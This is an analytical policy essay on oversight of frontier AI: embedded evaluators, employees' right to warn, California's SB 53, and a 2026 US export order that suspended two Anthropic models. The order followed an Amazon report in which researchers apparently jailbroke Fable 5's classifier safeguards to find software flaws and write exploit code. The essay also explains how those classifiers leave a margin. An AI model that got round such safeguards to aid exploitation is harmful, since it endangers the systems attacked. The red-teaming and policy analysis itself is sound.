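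Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work within the company. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could examine a model before the company's staff began to rely on it, which a test just before public release can't do. But a promise isn't a legal duty, and it doesn't by itself settle who picks the evaluators, what they may see, or whether they may publish a finding the company dislikes.

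### The right to warn

Employees already have the access that an auditor would need, but their contracts can stop them from talking. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about their systems' risks that the public didn't, and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. Ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and few laws covered the risks that worried the signatories.

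The letter came a few weeks after the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it would drop the condition. It is hard to think of a safety reason for such a promise, since it covered all criticism, not just dangerous details.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding their earnings;
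- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to allow open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks publicly after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most contentious, because an employee may misjudge what is safe to reveal. Under the letter's terms, staff should limit that danger by first using a proper confidential channel, where one exists, and by never releasing secrets unnecessarily. A company that doesn't want its staff to go to the press can therefore set up such a channel.

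Under SB 53, AI developers in California may not prevent employees who work on the most serious safety risks from telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law does not similarly protect employees who tell a newspaper, and it may not cover a software engineer who happens to notice a problem.

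### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June 2026. According to Capacity, officials tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

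The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the US order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought it was also the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

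Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. But the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the only evidence it had received was verbal and concerned a possible way to jailbreak Fable 5. It also said it had found a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

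Amazon had written that report. Its researchers had used prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Capacity, however, says that the company involved claimed to have jailbroken Mythos 5. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had little commercial reason to invent a problem with them. That makes its warning more credible, but it doesn't show that the problem was serious enough to justify the order.

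The government was now justifying its own actions on safety grounds, and its case had the weaknesses that critics find in the companies' arguments. It asked others to accept exceptional measures because of a threat it hadn't described, which is close to what securitisation theory would predict. It had one good reason for secrecy, which was that attackers could have copied a working jailbreak from a public account. But that didn't justify keeping the details from Anthropic, the company best placed to fix the problem.

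The restriction was also poorly matched to the danger. If someone could jailbreak Fable 5, an American criminal could do it as well as a foreign one, yet the order as written left Americans free to use the model. It also barred foreign nationals at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. Export control law, which is built around nationality and borders, was probably the quickest tool available. Ten days earlier, the president's order on voluntary reviews had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The Commerce Department used separate powers, but for these two models the effect was much like mandatory licensing.

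European law requires regulators to explain more. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it must state the exact grounds for the measure and hear the company first unless the matter is too urgent.

Officials may have had other motives, including hostility to Anthropic. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and that the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk in March. But in late June the administration also pressed OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic can't explain everything the government did. Even if officials were hostile, that wouldn't show that Amazon's finding was harmless.

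### Anthropic's argument from marginal risk

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit.

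If this is right, the marginal risk of what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero. The order also couldn't have kept the ability from foreigners, who could get it from a Chinese company that the US government doesn't control. Anthropic had made the opposite argument in April, when it restricted Mythos Preview because the model could do things other models couldn't. The two positions are consistent, because marginal risk can be high for one use of a model and low for another.

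But Anthropic tested only the examples in the report. A successful jailbreak shows the least that a technique can do, and someone who used it to find minor flaws might have gone on to find serious ones. This matters more for Fable 5 than for Haiku, because Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the best model in the world at finding and exploiting flaws. A government could reasonably fear a complete bypass. The other models' results don't show how much more Amazon's technique could do, which was the crucial question.

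Anthropic responded by explaining how its safeguards work. They use classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and also block some harmless ones to leave a margin for error. According to the company, Amazon's technique got responses to requests within that margin but did not unlock the dangerous abilities beyond it. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, after thousands of hours of testing that involved the US and UK governments. It also said that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

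This is fairly good evidence, although it comes from Anthropic's own summary. The company had a lot to lose, having confidentially filed to sell shares only weeks earlier. But anyone with the report and a few subscriptions could easily check its claims about the other models by repeating the tests, while nobody could test the claims in the Commerce Department's letter.

Anthropic also objected to the standard. It said that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The demand for such a process was reasonable, though Anthropic made it in the same week that it had to apologise for Fable 5's hidden limits.

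### How access returned

Access returned in stages after talks between Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put their number at around 100, while Wingrove and Metz say roughly 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month. Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Axios that Anthropic had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases". Fable 5 stayed offline. Wingrove and Metz wrote at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials.

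The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. If Anthropic was right that the technique was no threat, the change gave its customers a slightly worse product for very little added safety, but if the government was right, it closed a dangerous gap. The department could have helped people judge who was right by publishing an assessment of the jailbreak once the classifier was blocking it.

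In a second letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on the release of these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. So the formal restriction ended, but the company still has a strong reason to consult officials before each release, even though the president's review scheme is voluntary.

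Lutnick's public explanation mixed safety with commercial and strategic goals. He wrote that the work on Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). A model can contribute to that leadership without being safe.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on four things:

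1. how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little work it takes to turn into a real attack;
4. how easily someone could discover it.

The first measure is equivalent to marginal risk. Amazon's examples would score low on it if Anthropic's tests are correct. With a scale they both accepted, officials and companies would have had something definite to argue about in June. But the companies drafting the scale sell AI models or access to them, so they have an interest in low scores. A government would be unwise to adopt the scale without checking it independently.

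OpenAI also disliked the precedent. Gold reports that it accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default". Altman said he didn't like the idea of the government picking a company's customers. Anthropic had made that kind of choice when it selected the members of Project Glasswing, and the organisations it left out had no more right of appeal than those the government left out in June.

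Congress may yet look into the June decision. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight of AI companies among incoming committee chairs' promises. Those committees could ask the Commerce Department for the evidence behind its order, and hear it in a closed session if the details are still dangerous.
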